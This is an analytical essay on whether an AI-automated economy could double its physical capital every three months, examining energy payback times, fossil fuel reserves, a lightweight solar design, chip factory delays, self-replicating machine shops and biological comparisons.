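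The fastest combination is further from a three-month doubling time than its own doubling time suggests. Its growth rate would have to rise by half, from 1.84 to 2.77 per year, and construction delays slow growth more at higher rates. For today's methods, these delays reduce the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.68 per year, which in the one-industry formula is the effect of an average lag of 2.6 months. As a rough estimate, with that same lag, raising growth from 1.84 to 2.77 would take about 85% more output from the same capital.

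The same formula suggests that delays account for nearly the whole gap. If factories and machines could start work the moment someone paid for them, capital would double in about three months under Binder's fastest combination. Construction is never instant, but the calculation shows that building much faster than he assumes would help about as much as a major improvement in machinery.

Longer working hours are the other way to get close to a three-month doubling time with known methods. All of Binder's results for changed methods assume emergency hours. In his calculation for today's methods, plants that never stop grow 1.6 times as fast as plants at emergency hours, before counting delays. If running nonstop sped up the fastest combination of changed methods as much, it would double in about 3.3 months. Reaching three months would also require cutting the average lag to two months. Lightly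 built machines would have to run all 168 hours of the week without a breakdown, and owners would have to reinvest all output.

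## Whether energy supply could double in under three months

The fastest combination of known methods, which doubles capital in about 4.5 months, relies on an energy supply that grows equally fast and still comes largely from fossil fuels. Coal and gas could support several doublings, but oil could support only about one. Today's solar plants could not replace fossil fuels at that speed, because they take a year or more to generate the energy needed to build their replacements. Binder has designed a much lighter solar power system that could, in theory, double in between ten days and a month. If it works, energy would not prevent a three-month doubling. But with today's methods, even free energy would only shorten the whole economy's doubling time to about 5.5 months.

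### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of an energy system is the time it takes to deliver as much energy as it took to build. If making a solar panel from raw materials takes 100 megajoules (MJ) and the panel delivers 10 MJ a day, its energy payback time is ten days. If all the energy from such panels went into making more of them, their number could grow by at most a tenth per day. As with capital in general, the growth rate g cannot exceed 1/T, where T is the payback time. An economy that ran on these panels could not keep growing faster than that, however cheap everything else became. Doubling in three months therefore requires an energy payback time below 4.3 months, and well below that if some of the energy goes to other uses.

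Binder extends the idea to every industry in the US input-output tables. For steel, he calculates how long the industry would take to make all the steel in its own plant, including the steel in its suppliers' products. He assumes that industries run emergency hours, replace workers with robots and computers, and buy nothing that only human staff need.

| Industry | Payback time with today's energy sources | Payback time if everything runs on solar electricity |
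|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

With today's energy sources, the maximum growth rate of the whole economy is 1.15 per year, a doubling time of about seven months. Binder earlier found a rate of 0.88 for the same changes, presumably because the higher figure leaves out construction delays. With solar power, the rate falls to 0.48 per year, and doubling takes 17 months.

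Oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time with today's energy sources, and electric power has by far the longest in the solar case. Energy severely holds back growth only in the solar case. An oil industry with a payback time of 41 days could double in a month if it had all the steel and machinery it needed. The whole economy takes seven months to double because the industries that supply steel and machinery need capital too. A solar power industry with a payback time of 1.6 years needs at least 13 months to double, whatever its suppliers do. Its payback time would have to fall by a factor of more than four for it to double in three months.

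Engineers have also estimated energy payback without economic tables, by adding up the energy used to make each material in a panel. They get about a year for current silicon panels in large solar farms, which is reasonably close to Binder's 1.6 years. Some published figures are shorter because each unit of solar electricity is counted as the larger amount of fuel that a power station would have burned to generate it. This convention makes little sense in an economy that has stopped burning fuel.

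### How long fossil fuels would last

Oil can be burned only once, unlike copper, which stays in the capital stock and can be reused. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore estimates how much fuel went into building the capital that exists today, and how many more times the world could supply that amount.

Companies have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil. Roughly a third, or 500 billion, went into building today's capital, and people burned most of the rest in vehicles and for heating. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Building a second copy of the capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the oil people would go on using for other purposes in the meantime. The remaining oil is therefore enough for one doubling, but not for a second, which would require two more copies.

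The main text of the series puts the limit at a fourfold expansion, which is higher than the limit in its appendix. This holds only if no oil goes to any other use, because three more copies at 500 billion barrels each would take all the remaining oil.

Natural gas would last longer. Doubling the capital stock would take about 75 trillion cubic metres of the 790 trillion that remain, and a tenfold expansion would take about 675 trillion. The remaining gas would therefore allow three doublings, or nine months of growth at three months per doubling. Coal would not run out at any of these scales, although mines would have to go deeper. At five times the current capital stock, each tonne of coal would need about 2.5 times as much mining capital as now.

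The estimate for oil is rough. A reader commenting on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* noted that builders and manufacturers use less oil than other fossil fuels, and that some of the capital made with past oil is no longer in service. Companies also make oil from gas and coal commercially, though on a small scale. Binder replied that his limit applied only to today's production methods. The limited oil supply is therefore more a reason to switch fuels early than a fixed limit on growth. With three-month doublings, though, the switch would have to happen within months, and the plants that turn coal into oil would take time to build.

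Oil and gas would require more capital to extract before they ran out. If each barrel of oil and cubic metre of gas required twice as much capital as now, the maximum growth rate at emergency hours would fall from 0.79 to 0.73 per year. At five times as much capital it would fall to 0.58, and at ten times to 0.41. Poorer copper ore would have a far smaller effect, because metal mining uses much less capital than oil and gas extraction.

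Climate change could end fossil fuel use before scarcity does. The series describes burning coal on this scale as catastrophic for the climate. Binder estimates that an economy that stopped using fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double at today's production costs.

### Growth on electricity alone

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests several replacements for fossil fuels. It takes cost projections from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, divides each technology's cost among the industries that would build it, and replaces all fuel with electricity. These are the maximum annual growth rates at emergency hours.

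| Source of all electricity | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs | Doubling time at 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, no storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 12 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 18 months |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 13 months |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 17 months |

The comparable growth rate with fossil fuels is 0.79 per year. None of the alternatives reaches that rate, even at the costs projected for 2035, and none comes near the 2.77 per year needed to double in three months.

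The figures for solar and wind are also too high for a working grid. Solar without storage would leave factories idle at night, which conflicts with the assumption that they run around the clock. A reader objected that four hours of batteries is not nearly enough to make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. The calculation also omits long-distance transmission lines and backup power plants.

Another generous assumption is that one unit of electricity can replace three units of fuel. This is reasonable for vehicles, because electric motors waste far less energy than engines. But furnaces and kilns save much less when they switch to electricity, and a fast-growing economy would depend heavily on steel, cement and other materials that are made at high temperatures.

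Binder's later growth rate for a solar economy, 0.48, is lower than the 0.61 here, even though the later calculation removes offices and other purchases for human staff, which should raise the rate. The two calculations model solar plants differently, so the growth rate for today's solar technology is uncertain by at least a quarter. Both rates are several times too low for energy supply to double in under three months.

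### A solar system built to last one year

Binder then asked how short the payback time could become with better engineering. He chose solar because wind and hydroelectric power could not expand enough, and because nuclear plants are large and slow to build.

The payback time depends on how much material the system needs and how much energy it takes to make each kilogram. Manufacturers have limited room to reduce the energy per kilogram, because chemistry sets a minimum for turning ore into metal and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. Using less material offers far larger savings. Most of a modern solar panel's mass protects it outdoors for decades. Since durability is worth little in a fast-growing economy, Binder designed every part to last one year.

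His panel resembles the plastic sheeting that farmers lay over soil. Machines would unroll it on the ground and fix it in place with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that a layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick is enough. One layer captures visible light and the other the infrared that passes through the first. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, most of it plastic, whereas a square metre of glass panel weighs more than 10 kilograms.

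Making a square metre of solar panel takes about 4.1 MJ. A sunny site receives an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night. If the panel converts 25% of that to electricity and loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring, it delivers 200 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 40 watts. At that rate, it takes about 28 hours to produce the 4.1 MJ used to make it.

The rest of the system takes more energy to build than the panels do. Copper cables collect the current, and converters raise its voltage so that thinner lines can carry it over long distances. Aluminium lines on steel towers then take it to the factories. With overnight storage and 1,000 km of transmission, the system takes 0.90 MJ to build for each watt it delivers:

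- 0.57 MJ for cables, converters and transmission lines
- 0.17 MJ for storage
- 0.15 MJ for panels

Dividing 0.90 MJ by one watt gives a payback time of 10.4 days. It would be about five days if the factories were 100 km away, and four weeks if they were 3,000 km away. If every manufacturing process reached its thermodynamic minimum, the payback time at 1,000 km would be about three days.

For storage, Binder uses iron-air batteries, which release energy when iron rusts and store it when electricity turns the rust back into iron. Iron ore takes very little energy to produce. Iron-air batteries of this design return about 55% of the energy put into them, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries, but they need roughly a tenth as much material per unit of energy stored.

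Storage also reduces the metal needed for long transmission lines by spreading the current over the whole day. The heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so a line that carries all its power around midday loses more than one that carries the same total evenly. If the current follows the sun, peaking at noon and falling to zero at night, its average is 1/π of the peak, and the average of its square is 1/4 of the peak squared. Keeping losses the same then takes (1/4) / (1/π)², or about 2.5 times as much metal. At 1,000 km, the payback time is longer without storage, at 12.3 days, because the extra metal adds more to it than batteries would.

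### Counting delays and factories

Expanding the system requires mines, smelters and factories, which take time to process materials and energy to build, so an energy payback of ten days does not mean the system could double in a week.

The processing delays are short if robots do the work and the plants stand next to each other. On average, a unit of energy is used in manufacturing 2.4 days before the system first delivers power. Refining copper and nickel takes about a week, but the system needs little of either. Some delay is unavoidable because a solar field that robots finish at sunset produces no power until morning.

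The factories matter more. Binder gives the example of an aluminium smelting cell, which takes about 2.6 million MJ to build. It makes 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes about 62 million MJ. After 16 days, making aluminium has used as much energy as building the cell did. If the cell ran for years, the energy used to build it would hardly matter. But in an economy that doubles every two weeks, most cells would be only a few weeks old, so building them would add greatly to the energy used per tonne.

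When equipment grows at a rate g, its average age is 1/g. Faster growth therefore leaves less time to spread the cost of each factory, and the full payback time becomes

T = T₀ + gC

where T₀ is the payback time without the factories and C measures how much energy the factories take to build. For the system with storage and 1,000 km of transmission, T₀ is 10.4 days and C is 154 days squared. The fastest possible growth is the rate at which gT = 1, so

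154g² + 10.4g = 1

This gives g = 0.054 per day, a doubling time of 13 days. Smelting aluminium and making transmission towers account for almost half of C.

| Solar system | Payback time without factories | Shortest doubling time with factories | With factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the factories, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Next to the factories, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
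| 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

The last column leaves out transport. Even if materials spent 12 days in transit or waiting between each step and the next, the doubling time would stay between about ten days and a month.

These results depend on factories being much lighter and faster to build than today's. Most of the plants in Binder's design would take two to three weeks to build, including the time to make their materials, and the hottest ones would take up to five weeks. But elsewhere Binder expects robot crews to need three to six months to build a factory. The design also assumes that trucks would take far less energy to build, relative to the work they do, than today's trucks, mainly because they would run day and night.

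His best check replaces these light factories with the ones in the 2017 tables. The same solar energy system then takes 32 days to double, not counting any delays. This check uses data from real industries, but the solar equipment they would make is still hypothetical.

### How wrong the design could be

For a three-month doubling, the solar power system needs a growth rate g of only 2.77 per year, or 0.0076 per day, which is much slower than doubling in two weeks. It must also leave enough energy for everything else. At that rate, the formula gives a full payback time T of 10.4 + 0.0076 × 154, or 11.6 days. The system then spends a share gT of its energy, or about 9%, on expansion.

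That leaves a wide margin for error. If the payback time were five times as long, expansion would take 44% of the energy. If it were ten times as long, expansion would take 88%, which would leave too little for other uses. Slower construction would matter less than it does for a two-week doubling. As a rough estimate, with today's factories and an average construction delay of three months, the share would rise from 9% to a little over a quarter.

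The panels are the least proven part. Laboratories have made cells with two perovskite layers that convert 28% of sunlight into electricity, so the assumed 25% is plausible, but no company makes them at scale. Perovskites also break down in moisture and heat. Glass usually protects them, but this design uses plastic film and a coating of aluminium oxide about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on each side. The panels may not survive a year of sun, wind and hail.

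A shorter life would not rule out a three-month doubling, however. If the entire system doubled every three months but lasted only three months, the equipment wearing out at any moment would equal half of the equipment being installed. Expansion and replacement together would then take about 18% of the energy instead of 9%. Replacing only the panels more often would add much less, because they account for only about a sixth of the energy needed to build the system. It is also unclear how long the batteries would last, because researchers have tested one of their catalysts for only hundreds of hours. Binder estimates that using a simpler catalyst would lower the batteries' efficiency from 55% to about 50%.

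Bad weather is a more serious problem for the storage. Building the storage takes 0.17 MJ per watt, and each MJ of capacity takes 3.8 MJ to build, so the system can store about 12 hours of its average output. That covers a night but not several cloudy days or a dark winter. Developers could build in deserts near the equator, but that would often require longer transmission lines. Factories could also stop during bad weather, but then they would not run around the clock.

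Some of the materials are scarce. Binder compares what the system would need with known reserves, the deposits companies can mine profitably today. The figures are in millions of tonnes.

| Element | To supply 18 terawatts, about the world's current energy use | To supply 100 terawatts | Known reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.19 or less |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
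| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 140 |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 980 |

Caesium and iodine would run short after about two doublings of the world's energy supply. Companies could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and other perovskites might not need caesium. Tin and nickel would run short at close to 1,000 terawatts, a scale that would require almost twice the known reserves of nickel.

How fast mines can deliver metal would matter sooner than the size of reserves. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts current production at about 3.7 million tonnes of nickel and 23 million tonnes of copper a year. To install 18 terawatts of this system in three months, mines would have to supply nickel at five times the current rate and copper at nearly three times. Recycling could provide more metal later, since every part would wear out within about a year.

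The panels would need a lot of land, but not enough to limit the early doublings. At 40 watts per square metre, generating 18 terawatts would take 450,000 square kilometres. Extra panels to charge the batteries and make up for transmission losses would raise this to nearly 700,000, about the area of Texas. Land would become a problem after several more doublings, which would take only a year or two at three months each.

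Binder developed the design with the help of Claude, which also sized the factories and estimated how long they would take to build. Nobody has made a prototype. Binder says not to take the precise numbers too seriously, but he considers a payback time of around ten days fairly robust because the energy is spread over many components. This limits the effect of a mistake about any one component, but it helps less if a component was left out or if the estimates for all of them are too optimistic.

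### How much faster energy would help the rest of the economy

These doubling times are limits on energy supply alone. They show how quickly a solar power system could reproduce if other industries provided everything it needed on time, but not whether those industries could do so.

Binder tested the value of better energy technology by setting the cost of all energy in the 2017 economy to zero. This raised the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to only about 1.5 per year, which shortened the doubling time from about seven months to 5.5. Machine tools, steel and the other products that go into new factories then limit growth. The calculation leaves out construction delays, so the actual doubling time would be longer.

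Better solar technology would make a much larger difference if governments restricted fossil fuels. With today's solar plants, the economy would then take 17 months to double, so cheap energy could shorten the doubling time by up to a year. Sustaining the fastest growth would also require cheap energy, since Binder's estimates of four to eight months with improved or older methods still depend on burning fuel.

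## Whether robots, machine tools and chips could be copied in under three months

Even with unlimited cheap energy, physical capital could not keep doubling every three months if some essential equipment took longer than that to copy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves open whether robots, vehicles and chips would limit growth more tightly than energy. These products have long supply chains, so it is hard to calculate from basic physics how fast industry could make them. Most designs for self-copying machines of ordinary size have doubling times between four months and a year, and doubling in a few weeks would require much smaller machines. Advanced chips are harder to scale up quickly because their factories take years to build.

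### Payback times for machine tools and computers

Machine tools are the lathes, mills and grinders that make the parts of other machines, including other machine tools. US data suggest a payback time of 29 days, so machine tools could double in about 20 days if nothing else held them back. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the payback time of machine shops at 19 days.

That leaves room for delays. In an economy that doubles every three months, the machine tool industry would need all of its output for its own expansion only if new equipment took an average of six and a half months to start work.

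As averages for whole industries, however, these figures could hide a shortage of the most precise machines, which only other precise machines can make.

The payback time for computing is even shorter, at ten days, but this is how long computers would take to do the mental work that goes into making more computers. It leaves out the time needed to build a new chip factory, so it is little guide to how fast chips could be copied.

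### Why advanced chip factories are slow to build

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory in the United States, describes the main delays. A leading-edge factory, which makes chips with the smallest features, costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Companies introducing a new generation of chips have then needed another one to two years to get enough of the chips to work.

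This last stage is slow because engineers learn by making real wafers. Each wafer goes through thousands of steps over several months, and a change in step 50 might cause a defect in step 350. Some faults appear only when the factory is making a thousand wafers a day. AI could analyse a finished batch almost immediately, but each batch would still take months to make.

The factories also need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it produces dozens a year. Each costs about $300 million, weighs 180 tonnes and takes four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine months including installation. Customers must order 12 to 18 months ahead.

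The Samsung engineer thinks robots would help very little. Leading-edge factories already run automatically apart from maintenance and repairs, and a humanoid that fitted the wrong seal could ruin a lot of expensive work. Even if AI did all office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoids arrived tomorrow, the engineer expects leading-edge capacity to grow by 17–18% a year over the next two to three years, compared with 14% otherwise. At that rate, capacity would double in a little over four years instead of five.

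The engineer calls this forecast a guess, and it applies to an industry that still depends on today's suppliers. In an industrial explosion, robots would also build and run new factories for the suppliers. The one to two years of adjustment should shrink if companies copied a working factory instead of introducing a new generation of chips, since they would already know which settings work.

*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, concludes that a large expansion is still plausible, but that a different limit, a shortage of skilled people, will probably keep the total computation available from manufacturing growth below 10³⁶ operations by 2034. AI and robots could relieve a shortage of skills much more easily than they could speed up the assembly of lithography machines. The Samsung engineer does not consider technicians a serious constraint, because entry-level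 training takes only 8 to 10 weeks.

### Whether a larger chip industry could make up for the delays

In the comments on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggested that advanced chips could be the main limit on doubling physical capital, since doubling their production every year might already be difficult with current technology. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, even if computing is expensive, so a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. The reader doubted that extra spending could expand such a complicated industry so quickly, and thought chips might become the limit after the fourth doubling, if not the first.

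The strength of Binder's reply depends on how fast the economy is growing, because companies would have to build each chip factory for the larger economy that would exist when it opened.

Suppose chip factories would need 1% of all investment if they could start work immediately. If only chip factories had delays, they would need these shares instead.

| Average delay for chip factories | Economy doubles every year | Economy doubles every three months |
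|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| 6 months | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| 1 year | 2% | 14% |
| 2 years | 3.9% | 72% |

The economy could bear even a two-year delay if capital doubled every year, but if it doubled every three months, a one-year delay would be a heavy burden and a two-year delay would take most of the economy's investment.

Today's delays are too long for the faster case. A factory that takes two to four years to build has an average delay of about half that, or one to two years, not counting any time for adjustment. If robots built the factory in a year, and AI cut both the adjustment period and the time wafers spend in production to a third, as Binder assumes, the total delay could fall below a year.

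But ASML would need new assembly halls before it could make many more lithography machines, and its lens and laser suppliers would need new factories. Binder acknowledged that he had not investigated chips in detail and that a shortage within a broader industry might not show up in his calculation. His reply is convincing for yearly doublings, but a three-month doubling would require a much faster chip supply chain than any company has demonstrated.

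### Whether older chips would be enough

According to another reply in the same discussion, quickly expanding the EUV lithography used for leading-edge chips might be hard, but factories that make chips with larger features don't need it. Those chips are good enough for most motor controllers, sensors and power supplies.

Engineers can also choose simpler chips to avoid a slow manufacturing process. The lightweight solar power system in *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses ordinary silicon switches in its power converters because crystals of silicon carbide, the usual choice for new designs, grow too slowly. This makes the magnetic core 2.7 times as heavy.

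Advanced chips matter most in the data centres that would run the AI. Older chips could do the same calculations, but the data centres would need more of them and more electricity. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing would slow growth considerably. djbinder accepts that a thousandfold rise in computing costs could slow it severely, though he expects costs to keep falling.

Better software could also let existing chips control more robots. If AI needed half as much computation per robot, the same data centres could control twice as many. Without new chips, AI algorithms would have to double in efficiency every three months, instead of every year or so, for the number of robots to double that fast. That might happen during an intelligence explosion, but nobody knows how long it could continue.

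Older chip factories still need a lot of equipment. Using 2017 US data, *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that the semiconductor industry has to run for 235 days to use as much energy in production as went into its factories and equipment. The figure is 38 days for aluminium and 42 days for batteries. If capital doubled every three months, the average factory would be about 130 days old, so building chip factories would use nearly twice as much energy as running them.

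### What a self-copying set of machines would need

A skilled machinist with a good workshop can make almost any metal part of the workshop's own machines. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), the engineer Carl Feynman proposes replacing the machinist with an AI system and a small robot. His design, the Autofac, is a metal shed one metre across that weighs about 50 kg. The five-week copying time in his comment on Binder's series is based on this design.

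The shed contains a two-armed robot 30 cm tall and a computer-controlled mill and lathe. It also has an oven for hardening steel and machines for grinding tools, making ball bearings, winding motors, rolling screw threads, drawing wire and flattening sheet metal. The AI runs in a distant data centre and asks people for help when it gets stuck.

The Autofac relies on people to supply steel castings and a "starter pack" of about a kilogram that contains electronics, copper wire, grinding wheels, insulation and other parts. Designers of self-copying machines call such imported parts vitamins. Feynman estimates that steel makes up 92% of the Autofac's material by weight, lubricants and cutting fluid 6%, and everything else 2%.

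Weight is a poor measure of how close this is to a complete copy. As one commenter objected, making the electronics takes far more work than their weight suggests, and Feynman agreed that they are much more valuable per kilogram than steel. He took the percentages from the materials used by the whole US economy, not from a count of the parts in a finished design.

The last 2% leads back to most of modern industry. Another commenter, who had worked for a company with automated machining, listed what a minimal self-sufficient system would need:

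- factories for circuit boards and chips
- chemical plants for plastics and lubricants
- mines, smelters and wire mills
- heat-resistant linings for furnaces
- coatings that prevent corrosion

Each of these needs special equipment. The die that shapes wire, for instance, is too hard to cut easily on a mill or lathe, so the system also needs machines that cut metal with electric sparks. The commenter estimated that just automating the production of nearly any metal part would take excellent engineers 100 to 1,000 person-years. Capable AI could do that work quickly, but every extra process would still add machines to copy.

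If people keep supplying the missing parts, the supply of those parts limits growth. Feynman imagines a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic after three years, which would require a billion starter packs. While the Autofacs doubled every five weeks, deliveries of starter packs would have to double every five weeks too. Existing factories could support the early growth because the first thousand Autofacs would need only about a tonne of starter packs. Expanding physical capital worldwide would require copying the factories that made the packs.

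Engineers could reduce the number of parts that are difficult to make. The commenter with machining experience suggested powering robots and machine tools with oil pressure from one large pump. This would waste more energy than electric motors but would avoid the precision gearboxes that currently limit the production of humanoid robots.

A superintelligent AI might have little reason to seek the simplest system. Another commenter argued that it could manage a far more complicated economy than people can, and would ship specialised parts wherever they were needed. If so, the smallest complete set of machines would remain nearly as large as the whole economy, and estimates for the whole economy would be a better guide to doubling time than the Autofac.

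### Whether machines could run without people

Feynman's estimate assumes the AI could keep the machines running day and night. The commenter's former employer had been trying to fully automate production for more than a decade. Its machines often ran for over six hours without help, but operators still had to replace worn cutting tools once or twice a shift and then spend 30 to 60 minutes getting parts back to the right size. On some jobs they had to clear tangled metal shavings every 15 minutes. The vehicles the company had bought to carry parts between machines went unused for more than ten years.

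A robot with good hands and judgement could probably do most of this work. Even the partly automated system produced more than manual operation. But each type of problem that AI could not solve would need human attention, and fast growth could create more problems than people had time to solve. Feynman suggests sharing each solution with every Autofac. For this to work, the number of new problems per machine would have to fall faster than the number of machines rose. He describes this as only a hope.

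### Designs with published copying times

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives copying times for several designs, ranging from minutes to decades. This table adds the Autofac.

| Design | Mass | Time to make a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating space probe | 443 tonnes | 54 years |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 1 year |
| "Auxons", proposed by Lackner and Wendt | about 20 kg | 4.6 months |
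| 3D printers | 200–500 kg | 1 to 3 months, but not a complete copy |
| Autofac | 50 kg | 5 weeks, with a starter pack |
| Machines based on nanotechnology | microscopic | about 17 minutes |

The NASA design came from a 1980 study of how to build industry on the moon without sending all of it from Earth. Nobody has built the factory, the probe or the auxons, so their copying times are calculations. Freitas and Merkle also put the copying time for an ordinary industrial park or machine shop at several months to a year.

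The printers come closest to a demonstration, but calling what they make a "copy" can be misleading. RepRap is a project to develop a 3D printer that can make its own parts. The blog post *Machine replicates itself* reports that the project announced it had succeeded, but that the printer had made only the parts unique to its design, and people had bought the other components and added them by hand. Printing a machine's plastic brackets in a few days doesn't show that industry could make its motors and circuit boards equally fast.

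The Lackner–Wendt system is the fastest of the larger designs that don't rely on a starter pack. It would double in 4.6 months if each set of machines made one copy at a time. That is close to the fastest result for known methods in the input-output calculations, but neither figure confirms the other, because the first is for an untested design and the second is an estimate for an economy that includes almost every existing industry.

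### How making machines smaller could speed up copying

Most of the Autofac's speed comes from its small size. Feynman estimates that a full-size machine shop would take one year to copy. He gets this figure by subtracting the price of the steel from the price of the machines and treating the rest as a machinist's wages. A professional machinist agreed with the estimate.

A robot can work four times as many hours as a machinist, but he assumes that it would be clumsy and take twice as long over each job. Together, these changes cut the time to six months. Making every machine a fifth of its normal size then makes copying five times faster:

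1 year × 1/4 × 2 × 1/5 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks

The last step works because a small machine has less distance to cover. Suppose a cutting tool moves through metal at the same speed in a full-size workshop and in one built at one-fifth scale. In the small workshop, each cut is a fifth as wide and a fifth as deep, so the tool removes metal at 1/25 of the usual rate. But the parts contain only 1/125 as much metal, so the tool finishes them in a fifth of the time. Robot arms also have a fifth as far to reach.

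By the same calculation, machines half the normal size would double in three months, and full-size machines would take six. So the Autofac could be shrunk far less and still reach the threshold, if the one-year estimate is right. Another commenter guessed that copying a machine shop would take about five years, even without electronics and certain hard materials, because it contains so many screws and other repetitive parts. If that guess is right, an Autofac at a fifth of normal size would take six months to copy itself.

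Data on living things suggest a somewhat smaller gain. Freitas and Merkle compared 126 species with nine artificial designs and found that the copying time t, in seconds, rises with mass M, in kilograms, roughly according to

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

On this trend, a machine with 1/125 of the mass would copy itself 3.3 times faster instead of five times. The Autofac would then take nearly eight weeks, still well under three months. The trend gives a copying time of three months at a mass of about 40 grams. But individual cases can be far from the trend. For a 100-tonne factory it gives ten years, ten times NASA's figure.

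Tiny machines that could make only tiny goods would be of little use, so Feynman suggests letting them multiply first and then build larger machines. After two years, a million Autofacs would weigh 50,000 tonnes, while a full-size robotic machine shop that doubled every six months would have grown to only 100 tonnes.

### What does not get faster when it shrinks

Some equipment works worse at a small scale. Feynman points out that electric motors have to be larger in proportion to the rest of the machine, and that small ovens lose heat too quickly. He considers both problems manageable because motors and ovens make up a small part of the workshop.

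The heat problem is more serious for steel. He guesses that a steel mill needs to melt at least a cubic metre at a time, enough for about 100 Autofacs. The mill would have to be full size, so it would take as long to build as a normal mill unless an enormous number of small machines could share the work.

Chips would not benefit much either, because their features are already close to the smallest that manufacturers can make. Making a computer a fifth as long, wide and deep would leave far less room for its circuits. The speed of many chemical processes also depends on how fast molecules react, which a smaller tank would not change. The speed-up therefore applies mainly to cutting, shaping and assembling parts.

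Small machines also need a lot of power for their weight. The Autofac uses 3 kilowatts continuously, or about 9,000 MJ over five weeks. That is 180 MJ per kilogram of the new machine, compared with 13 MJ to make a kilogram of carbon steel, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Energy supply would have to double as fast as the machines, which today's solar plants could not do.

These limits don't rule out a three-month doubling with smaller machines. An economy could make screws and motors in miniature workshops and keep its steelworks and chip factories at full size. But the full-size industries would determine the whole economy's doubling time, unless they were a small enough part of it for extra investment to make up the difference.

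### What flies and rats show

Living things copy themselves much faster than factories do, and Davidson and Hadshar use this to estimate how fast an industrial explosion could eventually become. They look at animals with brains, which can at least respond to their surroundings. Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks, roughly half the three-month threshold. They exclude bacteria, some of which double in hours, because bacteria may be too simple to build complicated machines.

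This proves that no law of physics prevents a complex, mobile object from copying itself in under three months, but not that a factory could do it. A rat makes only rats, whereas an industrial system also has to make steelworks, cables and chips. Laboratory rats also depend on farms, where their grain takes months to grow. The six-week figure excludes those farms, just as the Autofac's five-week figure excludes the factories that make its starter packs.

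Food gives animals another advantage. One reader of the note argued that animals grow quickly because they eat ready-made organic compounds, which take little energy to turn into new tissue. Industry has to start from rock. The reader estimated copying times by dividing the energy needed to make a kilogram of equipment by the power that a kilogram of equipment uses:

payback time = energy per kilogram / power per kilogram

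If industrial equipment takes about 100 MJ per kilogram to make and has a power of 1 to 10 watts per kilogram, it would need roughly four months to three years to match the energy used to make it. Animals need only about 1 MJ per kilogram, so at the same power they could match it in one to twelve days.

The industrial figures come mostly from rough studies of self-copying spacecraft, and there appear to be few estimates for a complete industrial system on Earth. Under the formula, engineers would need about 9 watts per kilogram to reach a three-month doubling time at 100 MJ per kilogram. That is near the top of the assumed range, though the Autofac would use 60 watts per kilogram.

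Plants weaken the argument about food, since they make their own. Another participant raised the example of duckweed, a tiny floating plant for which the reader cited measured doubling times of 1.3 to 4.5 days. The reader replied that duckweed gets its carbon from the air and its minerals from water, so it doesn't have to crush rock or smelt ore. It also has almost no stem or roots to build. A machine made largely of carbon might share some of these advantages, but one made of steel and copper would not.

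Machines therefore won't necessarily copy themselves as fast as living things do. Freitas and Merkle suggest using living things as a minimum benchmark for future machines, but this assumes that engineers could overcome the disadvantages of metal and rock.

Davidson and Hadshar also don't treat biology as an upper limit on how fast machines could be copied. Animals spend much of their energy staying alive, and machines would not have to find food or fight disease. Freitas and Merkle think that microscopic machines could be 10 to 100 times as efficient as organisms of the same size, though they would need more power per unit of volume.

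### Biological machines and nanotechnology

AI might avoid the limits of steel machinery by using living material directly. A commenter on the note by Davidson and Hadshar proposed growing small, fly-like organisms whose numbers doubled every one to three days. The organisms would then merge and change form, as a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, into large "biorobots" that could build factories.

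Biorobots would avoid most of today's supply chains, but they are far more speculative than conventional robots. The proposal needs many separate animals to combine into one working machine, whereas insects undergoing metamorphosis rearrange only their own tissue. Another commenter objected that this might be impossible, and that even if it were possible, designing it would take a superhuman understanding of biology. Biorobots would still have to build the first steelworks and chip factories from ordinary materials.

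Nanotechnology could allow the fastest copying. Freitas and Merkle recount that the physicist Richard Feynman argued in 1959 that building things atom by atom would not violate the laws of physics. He suggested a top-down approach in which machine shops build ever smaller machine shops. Freitas and Merkle estimate that machines based on nanotechnology could copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds. At that speed, the 20 doublings needed for a millionfold increase would take less than six hours, although they estimate two and a half days.

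Such machines would still need energy and somewhere to release their heat. A single one could cool quickly because small objects have a large surface for their volume, but a thick layer of them would trap heat in the middle, much as a large machine does. Spreading them out would solve this but take up more land.

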